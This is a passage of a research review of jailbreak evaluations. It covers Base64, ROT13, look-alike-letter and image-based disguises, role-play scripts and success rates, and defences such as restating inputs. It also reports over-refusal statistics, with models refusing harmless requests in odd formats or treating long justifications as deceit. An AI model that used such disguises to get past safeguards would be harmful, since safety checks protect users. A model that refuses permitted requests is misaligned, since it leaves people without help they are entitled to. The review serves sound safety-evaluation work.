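The third attack was a role-play script from a public website. GPT-4 complied with it on 86% of the 317 requests, while Claude never did. There is some evidence that Anthropic had trained this version of Claude to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed against it. The same model complied with 12 of 32 requests in Base64. This fits both the coverage argument and the idea of conditional policies, since Anthropic had apparently protected Claude against one class of disguise but not another. The fix was also crude, because Claude refused even a harmless control request under the role-play scripts.

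### How much the encoding did

Base64 was the main example of mismatched generalisation, but it is a less straightforward example when only the request is encoded. GPT-4 complied with three of the 32 requests in Base64 and one in plain text, a difference that could easily be chance. It refused 88% of the Base64 requests. Claude refused 97% and complied with none. If safety training had simply failed to generalise to Base64, both models should have complied with many more.

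Most of the effect appeared only when the reply also had to be in Base64. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written. A model that starts its answer in readable English is more likely to go on to refuse than one that starts in Base64. They note that attacks which dictate the opening words of a reply, their main example of competing objectives, exploit the same property. Their inference also fits the account of shallow safety alignment.

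Mismatched generalisation may still explain the failure. Safety training presumably showed the models refusals in ordinary language and hardly ever in Base64, so they may have recognised the requests as harmful without having learned to produce a refusal in Base64. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that the 34% and 38% are poor estimates of the effect of encoding a request by itself.

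Other disguises also had modest effects. Removing the vowels from sensitive text led GPT-4 to comply with 16% of requests and Claude with 6%. Replacing letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols produced compliance rates of 9% and 0%. Burying a request among unrelated ones, without encoding anything, was more effective than Base64, with rates of 44% for GPT-4 and 47% for Claude. How strange a prompt looked was therefore a poor predictor of whether these two models would refuse it.

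### From unreadable to obeyed

GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with one of the 32 requests in the main Base64 condition, the same number as in plain text. Most of its replies to the other 31 were unclear. When it received only the encoded text, all 32 replies were unclear.

Wei and colleagues based their claim that a new ability can open a new gap in safety training on the contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This evidence is somewhat stronger because GPT-4 was otherwise the safer model. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, three role-play attacks succeeded between 78% and 97% of the time against GPT-3.5 and between 50% and 75% against GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore resisted better when both models could understand the prompt, but did worse on a kind of input that only it could read.

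The comparison still covers only two models, which differed in training data and safety training as well as ability. It shows that a more capable model can have a weakness its predecessor lacked, but not how often this happens or whether the weakness persists in later models. A third model might read Base64 even better and refuse harmful requests written in it.

ROT13, the letter-shifting cipher, gives an idea of the stage in between. GPT-4 complied with five of the 32 ROT13 requests (16%, half the rate for Base64), refused seven and gave unclear replies to 20. Among the 12 clear replies, the compliance rate was 42%. Twelve replies are too few for a firm estimate, and GPT-4 may have refused some of the seven requests without understanding them. Even so, the low overall rate reflects GPT-4's difficulty reading ROT13 more than its caution.

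Maddula (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in small models that anyone can download (*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*). Maddula converted each of 300 harmful requests into six other forms by fixed rules and sent all 2,100 prompts, including the originals, to five models with between three and nine billion parameters (adjustable weights). An automated judge sorted the 10,500 replies into harmful compliance, safe response, failure to understand, and replies too garbled to classify. The models complied with 22.9% of requests in plain text but only 0.13%, or two of 1,500, in Base64. The share of requests they failed to understand rose from 0.27% in plain text to 65.6% in Base64.

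Every encoded prompt had a plain-text version, so Maddula could check how much of the fall in compliance came from models failing to understand the request. The models had complied with 343 of the plain requests. When given those requests in Base64, they misunderstood 299, responded safely to 34 and produced garbled text for the other ten. Some of the misunderstandings were confident. Mistral 7B answered an encoded request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce, and Gemma 3 4B answered one about making a chemical with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

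The averages in this study can mislead because one model, Mistral 7B, dominates them. It complied with 91% of the harmful requests in plain text, so it had very little safe behaviour that could fail to generalise. The other four models complied with about 5.8% of plain requests, compared with 0.7% when the prompts contained emojis and 0.9% when they contained invisible characters. The models could read both forms almost perfectly. For these four, unusual but legible text went with fewer harmful answers, the opposite of what mismatched generalisation would predict. However, Maddula's templates for these two forms also phrased the request as a question, so the characters themselves may not have caused the drop.

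Gemma 2 9B gave a safe response to 83% of the Base64 requests. The judge found it had misunderstood only 61 of its 2,100 prompts across all seven forms. Either it could read much of the Base64 and recognised the harm, or it declined strings it could not read. Maddula counts a short refusal as safe in both cases. He ran no harmless requests through the same encodings. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats this omission as a general weakness of such tests. The judge was also more likely than a human annotator to label a reply a misunderstanding, so the 65.6% may be somewhat too high.

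### Reading aloud and answering

In all of these tests the model was supposed to decode a request and carry it out. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked the model only to decrypt a text and write down the result. The right output is a known string, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count.

Researchers encrypted 278 texts in nine ways, producing 2,502 samples. Of the texts, 78 were harmless, 100 were harmful instructions and 100 were openings of harmful replies. They then tested whether five models from 2024 could decrypt the samples. As expected, none could decrypt text protected by strong modern encryption, so the safety analysis used only the four easiest ciphers.

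Maskey and colleagues score safety on two dimensions, each as a fall in decryption accuracy compared with harmless text:

instruction refusal = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful instructions

generation safety = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful replies

They want the model to rarely refuse to decrypt a harmful question, and they regard such refusals as over-caution because writing out the question gives nobody a harmful answer. They want it to refuse often when the encrypted text is a harmful reply, since decrypting that would produce the harmful text itself.

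Claude 3.5 Sonnet did roughly the reverse of what Maskey and colleagues wanted. It decrypted 71% of the harmless texts exactly, 46% of the harmful instructions and 51% of the harmful replies, so it held back more on the instructions than on the replies. GPT-4o treated the three kinds of text almost alike, scoring 48%, 42% and 47%. GPT-4o mini scored 36%, 19% and 18%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large could read so little of the encrypted text that their safety can't be judged from these results. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models with some skill at decryption fail on at least one of the two dimensions.

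Their measure of generation safety is weaker than its name suggests. Most of the "harmful replies" were short openings in which a speaker agrees to help and gets no further. Decrypting one reveals no dangerous information, so a model's willingness to do it is weak evidence that it would write out full harmful instructions.

A fall in accuracy also does not necessarily mean that the model refused. Besides exact matches, Maskey and colleagues report BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how much the word sequences in two texts overlap. A refusal to decrypt lowers both measures because it shares almost nothing with the right answer, while a single wrong letter prevents an exact match but leaves most of the overlap.

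Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read three of the four ciphers very well, with overlap scores of at least 0.98 on harmless text. For two of these, exact matches were about 35 percentage points lower on harmful instructions, and overlap fell just as far, to about 0.65, as one would expect if Claude declined around a third of the texts outright. For the third cipher, exact matches fell nearly as much, from 90% to 58%, but overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so Claude apparently wrote out most of nearly every harmful instruction with small errors. Maskey and colleagues interpret these near misses as partial suppression, in which the model softens a dangerous word, but they could also be ordinary copying errors.

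Claude seems to have refused the same 100 instructions much less often in one cipher than in two others that it read about equally well. This is closer to a clear example of mismatched generalisation than the 2023 Base64 result, because the task and the form of the reply stayed the same and only the cipher changed. However, the difference in refusals is an inference from accuracy scores for a single model from 2024, because nobody counted the refusals.

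Maskey and colleagues also tested content guards, separate classifiers that label a request or reply safe or unsafe. When Llama Guard checked the encrypted input before it reached GPT-4o, GPT-4o decrypted 41% of the harmful instructions exactly, compared with 42% with no guard. When Llama Guard checked the decrypted output instead, the figure dropped to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on harmless text. A filter that blocked unlikely-looking strings cut GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless text in one common cipher from 90% to 10%, but did not block another cipher at all.

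These results suggest a less demanding remedy than full safety-capability parity. A guard that cannot decode a cipher may still detect harmful content if it checks the text after a more capable model has decoded it. This would not have helped in the main Base64 condition, where the reply was also encoded.

### Pictures of words

Putting words into an image changes the form of a text without a cipher. Broomfield and colleagues wrote 500 harmful requests with the help of language models and presented them in 13 forms, including plain text, a single image of the words, and several images each containing part of them. They tested six models from 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

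Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests in plain text and to 72% when the same words appeared in a single undisguised image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 1% in text, almost zero with a single image, and 25% when the words were spread over several images. Pictures of the words lowered GPT-4o mini's rate from 9% to between 0% and 4%, but adding a substitution cipher raised it to as much as 46%. The models were vulnerable to different forms of input, and a developer who had tested one form could not have predicted the result for another.

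An automated grader scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it served the harmful purpose, and an attack counted as a success if any of its runs scored above zero. With three runs, an attack that works one time in ten would count as a success about 27% of the time. This rule inflates all the success rates but cannot explain a jump from 3% to 72%. Replies scored zero both when the model refused and when it failed to decode the text, so a low success rate could reflect either.

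Some of the low rates probably came from models refusing the format itself. Broomfield and colleagues put 90 harmless requests into two of the multi-image forms, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of them. They suggest that, contrary to the coverage argument, ciphers may be more common in safety training than in pretraining, because developers have added known attacks to the safety data. A model may then learn to refuse ciphers regardless of their content.

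Their most informative experiment tested a defence. They first told GPT-4o to restate the input in plain English without responding to it, then gave it the restatement as a new request. If GPT-4o refused the restatement, the system returned that refusal. Otherwise, GPT-4o answered the original input. This reduced the success rate of the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while the refusal rate for harmless requests rose only from 13% to 17%. With NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filtering system, the attacks succeeded 7% of the time, but 42% of harmless requests were refused.

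GPT-4o performed every step without any new safety training. It must have been able to read most of the disguised requests, because it restated them, and it must already have been disposed to refuse them in plain English, because it refused the restated versions. But it had no habit of refusing them in their disguised form. This is almost exactly what mismatched generalisation means, and a lack of ability or of safety training on these subjects would not easily explain the result. Restating a request may also remove wording that pushes the model to comply, so competing objectives could account for part of the improvement.

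### Reworded requests to newer models

Every model in these experiments is old or small by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic's system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of each new model, cover much stronger models, but their relevant tests use a milder kind of disguise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic found that its standard harmful requests had become too easy to reveal differences between models, so it generated new ones on 14 subjects and rewrote them to make the harmful intention less explicit. One request kept its practical questions about contacting vulnerable young people but no longer stated the criminal purpose. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.18% of the 70,000 prompts in this test, all in English, compared with 99.11% of the standard requests in English, so the rewording made no visible difference.

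Three other Claude models dropped slightly: Opus 4.5 from 99.48% to 99.28%, Sonnet 4.5 from 98.60% to 98.40%, and Haiku 4.5 from 99.00% to 98.62%. These drops are much smaller than any in the experiments on ciphers and pictures.

The comparison only approximates asking the same thing twice, because the standard set consisted of handwritten prompts, while the reworded set started from different requests that a model had generated. The reworded set also left out high-yield explosives, a category that Anthropic had recently added to the standard set. Even if both sets had started from the same requests, a request that hides its purpose is not strictly equivalent to one that states it, and some of the reworded prompts may have been less harmful.

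More importantly, the reworded prompts were in fluent English, as are most safety training examples, so the coverage argument predicts high scores on them. The scores do show that recent models respond to more than the most obvious wording, which a list of forbidden phrases could not do. But the old experiments tested weak models with ciphers and pictures, while the new one tested strong models with polite English, so the difference in results could reflect progress, an easier test, or both.

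Later releases have not moved steadily in one direction either. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that harmless response rates on single harmful requests remained high. But in its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's safety tests, Anthropic acknowledges that the model gave undesirable responses to such requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Rewording had its largest effect on harmless requests. For the same Opus 4.6 evaluation, Anthropic generated another 70,000 prompts that touched on sensitive subjects but asked for nothing harmful, and added elaborate justifications and academic detail. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of these requests, compared with 0.04% of the standard harmless requests in English. In one of the elaborate requests, a supposed medical student preparing a talk asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure, and Sonnet 4.5 treated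 the long explanation as a sign of deceit. Opus 4.6 answered the same question and refused only 0.04% of the elaborate requests overall.

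## Controls that separate judging a request from reacting to its format

Anthropic could tell that Sonnet 4.5 treated long justifications as suspicious because it had tested harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones. Most experiments with encoded text lack that comparison, so a high refusal rate may only mean that the model rejects the format. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reviews eleven papers on attacks that transform a request. Only one of them applied its transformations to a set of harmless requests and reported how often models treated them as unsafe. The highest rate was 40%. Wei and colleagues included a single harmless control prompt.

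The researchers then ran the missing comparison on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B. Each model received 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in three forms: plain text, encoded text inside a wrapper, and plain text inside the same wrapper. The wrapper is a short template that announces an encoding and asks the model to work with it. The main encoding swaps some letters for look-alikes from another alphabet, so a person sees almost no difference but the model receives different characters.

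### Matched requests and a plain-text baseline

The requests come from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public test set that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks about businesses that have misused donations. If the harmless requests had been about cooking, a model that refused every mention of fraud would have seemed to be detecting harm. Matching the topics removes most of that problem. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so even a well-behaved model might refuse a few. The harmful requests are also slightly longer, averaging 86 characters against 74, but correcting for length changed no model's harm gap by more than 0.024.

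The plain-text baseline guards against mistaking a model's general habits for an effect of the encoding. Refusing 99% of harmless encoded requests is a large change for a model that refuses 10% of them in plain text, but a small one for a model that refuses 95%. The researchers made this mistake at first. They measured Tülu 3 only on encoded requests, at successive stages of its training, and saw it refuse fewer and fewer harmless ones. They concluded that training was restoring its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When they added the plain-text measurements, they found that Tülu was refusing fewer harmless requests in plain text too, and they withdrew the claim.

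### Whether the model can read the text

The researchers also measured each model's decoding ability by asking it to restate the encoded requests. All four models could decode the look-alike letters, with scores between 0.88 and 0.98, but none could decode Base64.

Mistral's results show why it is necessary to check whether a model can read an encoding. In a second encoding, which uses Unicode's bold mathematical letters, Mistral refused all 100 harmful requests, so a test with only harmful requests would have given it a perfect score. It also refused all 100 harmless ones. Its decoding ability was zero, so these refusals reflect a failure to read the requests and are not evidence of good or poor judgement. The other three models read the bold letters perfectly.

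The decoding check also has to cover harmless requests. If a model decodes harmful and harmless requests at different rates, a difference in refusals may only reflect that. Tülu had the largest gap here, decoding 88% of the harmful requests in look-alike letters and 78% of the harmless ones. A model may also refuse to restate a harmful request that it has decoded, which would look like a failure to decode. Harmless requests mostly avoid this problem. Scoring also has to allow for small errors. An early rule rejected nearly word-for-word restatements over a single wrong word, and a better rule changed 328 results across two models from "could not decode" to "decoded".

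### The benign arm

With both kinds of request in both forms, the harm gap is a subtraction:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched harmless requests

The table gives the refusal rates as shares, so 0.92 means 92 of 100 requests.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, look-alike | Harmless, plain | Harmless, look-alike | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
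| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. In plain text, it is 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen. In look-alike letters, Qwen keeps three-quarters of its gap (0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61), but Llama's falls to 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00 because it refuses harmless requests as often as harmful ones. A test that used only harmful requests would miss this and rank Llama as the safer model, since Llama refuses 99% of them and Qwen refuses 91%.

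Mistral refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, when they were written in look-alike letters. Its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 38% in plain text to 91%, which on its own would suggest that the disguise made the model far safer, but the number of harmless requests it refused also rose, from one to 63.

No model refused noticeably fewer harmful requests in look-alike letters than in plain text. The models still refused requests in the encoding, but they were worse at distinguishing those that deserved refusal from those that did not. This differs somewhat from the failure that mismatched generalisation predicts.

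Larger benchmarks have the same ambiguity. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 264 harmful prompts, both as written and disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The disguises raised the overall share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the prompt, errors in judging the replies, and refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak. Testing the models on harmless requests in the same disguises would reveal refusals triggered by the format.

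### The wrapper without the encoding

An encoded request has different characters from a plain one and also adds a wrapper. Putting the same wrapper around plain text separates the effects of these two changes, and those effects differ between models.

The wrapper caused most of the drop in Llama's harm gap. In a separate run, Llama refused 10% of harmless requests in plain text and 83% of the same requests when the wrapper surrounded them, still in ordinary English. Its harm gap fell from 0.83 to 0.16. For Tülu, the wrapper accounted for 0.28 of a total loss of 0.37. Qwen refused 11% of harmless requests without the wrapper and 12% with it, but 33% once the letters were changed as well. Mistral's gap rose from 0.36 to 0.48 with the wrapper, though this could be chance, and then fell to 0.27 with the encoding. If only plain text and encoded text had been compared, all of these losses would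 have been attributed to the encoding.

One weakness of the control is that the wrapper falsely describes plain text as encoded, and a model may refuse because of that contradiction. The researchers also didn't test encoded text without the wrapper. Their split of the effect between wrapper and encoding therefore depends on adding the wrapper first, and it might differ if the encoding were added first.

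An overlapping team, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), found a cleaner example of a reaction to form alone. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, they attached a plain white picture to requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 models that accept both text and pictures, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank picture clearly changed the models' overall willingness to refuse in 17 settings, making models stricter in ten and looser in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose only from 90.1% to 96.8%. A test using only harmful requests would have made this look like a small gain in safety.

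The models in this experiment had up to 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to the smallest models. But Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B showed no clear shift with the blank picture, whether or not they reasoned first.

### Judging the replies

These experiments produce thousands of replies, so researchers usually use another model to label them. A refusal judge labels whether the tested model declined, and a harm judge classifies whether the reply would help someone do harm. The two judges tend to err in opposite directions.

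*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* used GPT-5 mini to judge refusals, with instructions to count replies that merely repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two models from other developers relabelled a sample of 200 replies under the same definition and agreed with at least 90% of its verdicts in each group. They also sorted the refusals by type. One estimated that 63% were repetitions or irrelevant replies, and the other estimated 49%. A refusal rate of 99% in this experiment therefore means that the model almost never engaged with the request, not that it explicitly declined 99% of the time.

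The researchers recalculated each harm gap without the replies that only repeated the request. The gaps barely changed for requests written in look-alike letters (Llama's changed by 0.002). Two other encodings failed this check on three of the four models, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The check does not remove irrelevant replies.

They also tried a harm judge that labelled each reply as a successful jailbreak or not. On harmless plain-text requests, which contained no jailbreak, it labelled between 61% and 70% of the replies as successful. It was detecting whether the model had answered, so they discarded every success rate it had produced.

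This is an old problem. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, paid people to rate 1,361 replies for how far each jailbreak had succeeded, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. An automatic method that searched replies for refusal phrases, and counted everything else as success, scored them 0.48 too high on average. Souly and colleagues proposed a grader that also considers how useful the answer is:

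score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A rambling reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0. On average, this grader's scores were only 0.012 higher than people's.

They also found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable, which helps explain why so many produced empty answers. When they put harmless exam questions through 37 jailbreaks, GPT-4o tended to do worst with those that were best at getting past refusals. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless topics such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and found that jailbreaks could reduce accuracy by up to 92%. Developers can no longer count on this loss. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and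 colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort.

Later comparisons suggest that graders do better when they break the judgement into parts. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six graders on replies that people had labelled. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human labels on 92.3% of the replies in one collection, and StrongREJECT matched them on 89.5%.

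*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic, reporting that four established judges did only slightly better than chance on replies from a range of attacks and models. But the researchers kept only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. This removed plain refusals, which are easy to label, so the result applies to hard cases rather than a typical test.

Judges can also make models look too safe. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models grade the same 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 128 that complied with a harmful request, while Llama-3.1-8B found none. The two still agreed on 78% of the replies, mostly because so many were obvious refusals. This agreement therefore did not show that Llama could recognise compliance. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a related fault in some dedicated safety classifiers,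 which pass a harmful reply if it opens with a refusal.

Replies to encoded requests are even harder to grade. In another of Bin Safi's collections, the graders' counts of how many of the 100 replies to encoded requests were not refusals ranged from 49 to 100. The instructions had no category for garbled decoding, so each grader had to put such replies in a category that didn't fit. Maddula's separate label for failure to understand avoids much of this problem.

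### How much could be chance

With 100 requests per cell, a harm gap has a standard error of

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. For Qwen in look-alike letters this comes to 0.054, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.72. The drop in the harm gap from plain text to look-alike letters was too large to be chance for Llama, Tülu and Qwen. Mistral's drop of 0.09 was not.

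Ranking models also requires an estimate of noise. The researchers simulated four identical models answering the same 100 harmful requests in look-alike letters. The highest and lowest refusal rates typically differed by 0.04 by chance, and by more than 0.07 only about one time in twenty. The real models differed by 0.08, so a ranking based on harmful requests would have relied on a difference barely outside the range expected from chance. On harmless requests, the real models differed by 0.69, while identical models typically differed by 0.08. Repeating a test also changed the harm gap by 0.01 to 0.06, even with settings meant to make replies repeatable.

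The harm gap becomes harder to interpret when refusal rates are close to 0 or 1. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, can help here. The theory treats a model as if it gave every request a suspicion score and refused those above a threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used it to measure two things separately:

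d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones. The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ measures how far apart the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless requests lie. c is the threshold, and when it is lower, the model refuses more harmful and harmless requests alike. Across 13 models, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the developer's standing instructions changed c much more than d′.

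Mistral's loss is larger when measured by d′ than by the harm gap. Its harm gap fell only from 0.37 to 0.28 in look-alike letters, but it could not have started above 0.38 because the model refused just 38% of harmful requests. With a standard small correction for rates near zero, its d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.0, which means Mistral lost about half of its ability to separate the two sets by this measure.

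The controls also suggest that Llama didn't refuse nearly everything in look-alike letters only because it had become stricter. If it had kept its plain-text d′ of about 2.6 and become strict enough to refuse 99% of harmful requests, it would have refused around 38% of harmless ones, or about two-thirds if it had refused 99.9% of harmful requests. It actually refused 99% of the harmless requests, so strictness alone is an unlikely explanation, provided that the bell curves describe the model reasonably well. The researchers leave the question open.

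### A second encoding with a different result

Bold letters gave a different pattern from look-alike letters. Of the seven encodings the researchers tried, these were the only two that more than one model could read without repeating too many requests. With bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 0.18, compared with zero for look-alike letters. Qwen refused 86% and 9%, a gap of 0.77, close to its plain-text gap. Tülu refused 44% and 6%, a gap of 0.38. So the complete loss of the harm gap was specific to Llama with look-alike letters.

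The refusal rates for harmful requests are more worrying than the gaps. Llama refused 92% of these requests in plain text and Tülu refused 95%, but both refused far fewer in bold letters, which they could read perfectly. This is what mismatched generalisation predicts. The two models were therefore too strict in one unusual alphabet and too lax in another, and nobody could have predicted either result from the other.

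The experiment had only two usable encodings and tested only four small models from 2024, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers also chose their encodings and cut-offs using the same 200 requests on which they report results, so the exact figures might not hold for new requests. The experiment is better evidence that a test with only harmful requests can mislead than of how often models behave this way.

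### What further training changed

The four models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what safety training does. For Tülu 3, however, the Allen Institute for AI released a copy of the model after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The training data included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to discourage needless refusals. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes safety tests that measured refusals of disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

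*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* runs its comparison on all three copies. The shortfall in the last column is the plain-text harm gap minus the look-alike harm gap.

| After | Plain, harmful / harmless | Harm gap | Look-alike, harmful / harmless | Harm gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.00 / 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Preference tuning | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
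| Reinforcement learning | 0.96 / 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Over the last two stages, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 in look-alike letters. The rise for look-alike letters has a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.38, so it is unlikely to be chance. Because both forms improved by about the same amount, the encoded requests remained almost as far behind plain text as before. Testing only harmful encoded requests would have suggested that the later training did nothing for safety or even harmed it, because refusals of those requests fell slightly, from 99% to 94%.

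Nearly all of the improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Calculated from the rates in the table, d′, a signal detection measure of how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, stayed at about 2.7 in plain text from the first copy to the last. In look-alike letters it went from 1.4 to 1.6, a change well within the error for 100 requests. This suggests that the later stages made Tülu less quick to refuse but not noticeably better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The estimate is rough, particularly because the first copy refused every harmful request in plain text.

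This is also only one training recipe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the set of prompts a model was vulnerable to changed more when fine-tuning used different safety examples than when the same training run was repeated. The shortfall could therefore be smaller or larger with another developer's data.

### Refusing everything as a policy

A developer might argue that a model should refuse all requests written in look-alike letters, because few people have an honest reason to write that way, those who do can retype the request, and a single harmful answer may matter a great deal. The researchers take no position on this.

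The reply has some merit, but the results count against leaving such a policy to the model. Llama applied it inconsistently, refusing most harmless requests in ordinary English when a wrapper merely mentioned an encoding, yet failing to refuse 41% of harmful requests in bold letters. A short program can detect unusual alphabets far more reliably and leave the model to judge the requests that get through. A developer who does want the model to refuse every encoded request still needs the benign arm to measure how many ordinary users the model turns away. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of ability for a similar reason, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

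The policy is also much harder to defend for rare inputs that are not disguises, such as an irrelevant picture or a request in Yoruba.

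## Comparisons across languages

Low-resource languages such as Yoruba, Khmer and Swahili have millions of speakers, so a failure to refuse harmful requests in them affects ordinary users as well as people trying to get around the rules. Comparing languages is also close to a natural experiment. Researchers outside a developer cannot choose how much Yoruba goes into a model, but each language already has a different share of the web, and a translator can keep the meaning of a request roughly constant across languages.

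The cause of a failure to refuse is harder to identify in this experiment than in one with an encoding. Base64 is common in pretraining data and probably rare in safety data, whereas a low-resource language is usually scarce in both, so the failure could originate in either stage. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) suggests that thin coverage in pretraining could weaken a model's recognition of harmful content, while thin coverage in safety training could weaken its refusals. Separating the two effects would require figures on each language's coverage at each stage, which developers seldom publish.

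### What changes besides the language

Translation may alter a request. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) used Google's translation service to put requests into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The researchers, who spoke none of these natively, checked the translations using their knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. They acknowledge that neither this check nor any automatic score can guarantee that a native speaker would find the translated request as harmful as the original. A clumsy translation could hide the harm from the model or make the request too vague to be dangerous.

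The model may also understand less in lower-resource languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by up to 20 percentage points in these languages for Llama-3.1-8B, and by up to 15 for Qwen2.5-7B. Safety training cannot explain the drop, because mathematics problems contain nothing to refuse. A model that loses this much ability may fail to recognize a harmful request, but it may also be unable to give a useful answer.

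Cultural content is harder to hold constant, because some harms exist only in a particular place. IndoSafety, a test set for Indonesian and related languages, includes requests about regional separatism, local religious tensions and supernatural claims. Three open models refused only 6% to 16% of its harmful requests. They refused far more of the requests translated from English in most languages. Many of the Indonesian requests concern subtler harms, such as misleading information, so the low rates may reflect the subject more than the language.

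Finally, the judge has to be able to read the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a multilingual testing exercise and uses the human annotator's verdict whenever it conflicts with the model judge's. It concludes that model judges are promising but still need human oversight, especially when the harm is subtle. According to the human verdicts, safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of all.

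### Three models in 23 languages

The first widely cited results date from 2023. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in Somali, reports that Yong, Menghini and Bach bypassed GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, and that Deng and colleagues found harmful replies more likely in these languages.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, note that earlier studies found more unsafe replies in languages with fewer resources. Their own comparison covers 23 languages, which they sorted into tiers by share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for pretraining. The high-resource tier had ten languages with more than 1% each, the medium tier had seven with between 0.1% and 1%, and the low-resource tier had six with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic,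 Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They gave three open models the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language, using Google Translate to translate the requests from English and GPT-4o mini to label the refusals.

The table gives the refusal rates in percent, with harmful requests first and harmless ones second.

| Tier | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
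| High | 94.5 / 1.7 | 83.5 / 0.6 | 85.6 / 0.9 | 87.9 / 1.1 |
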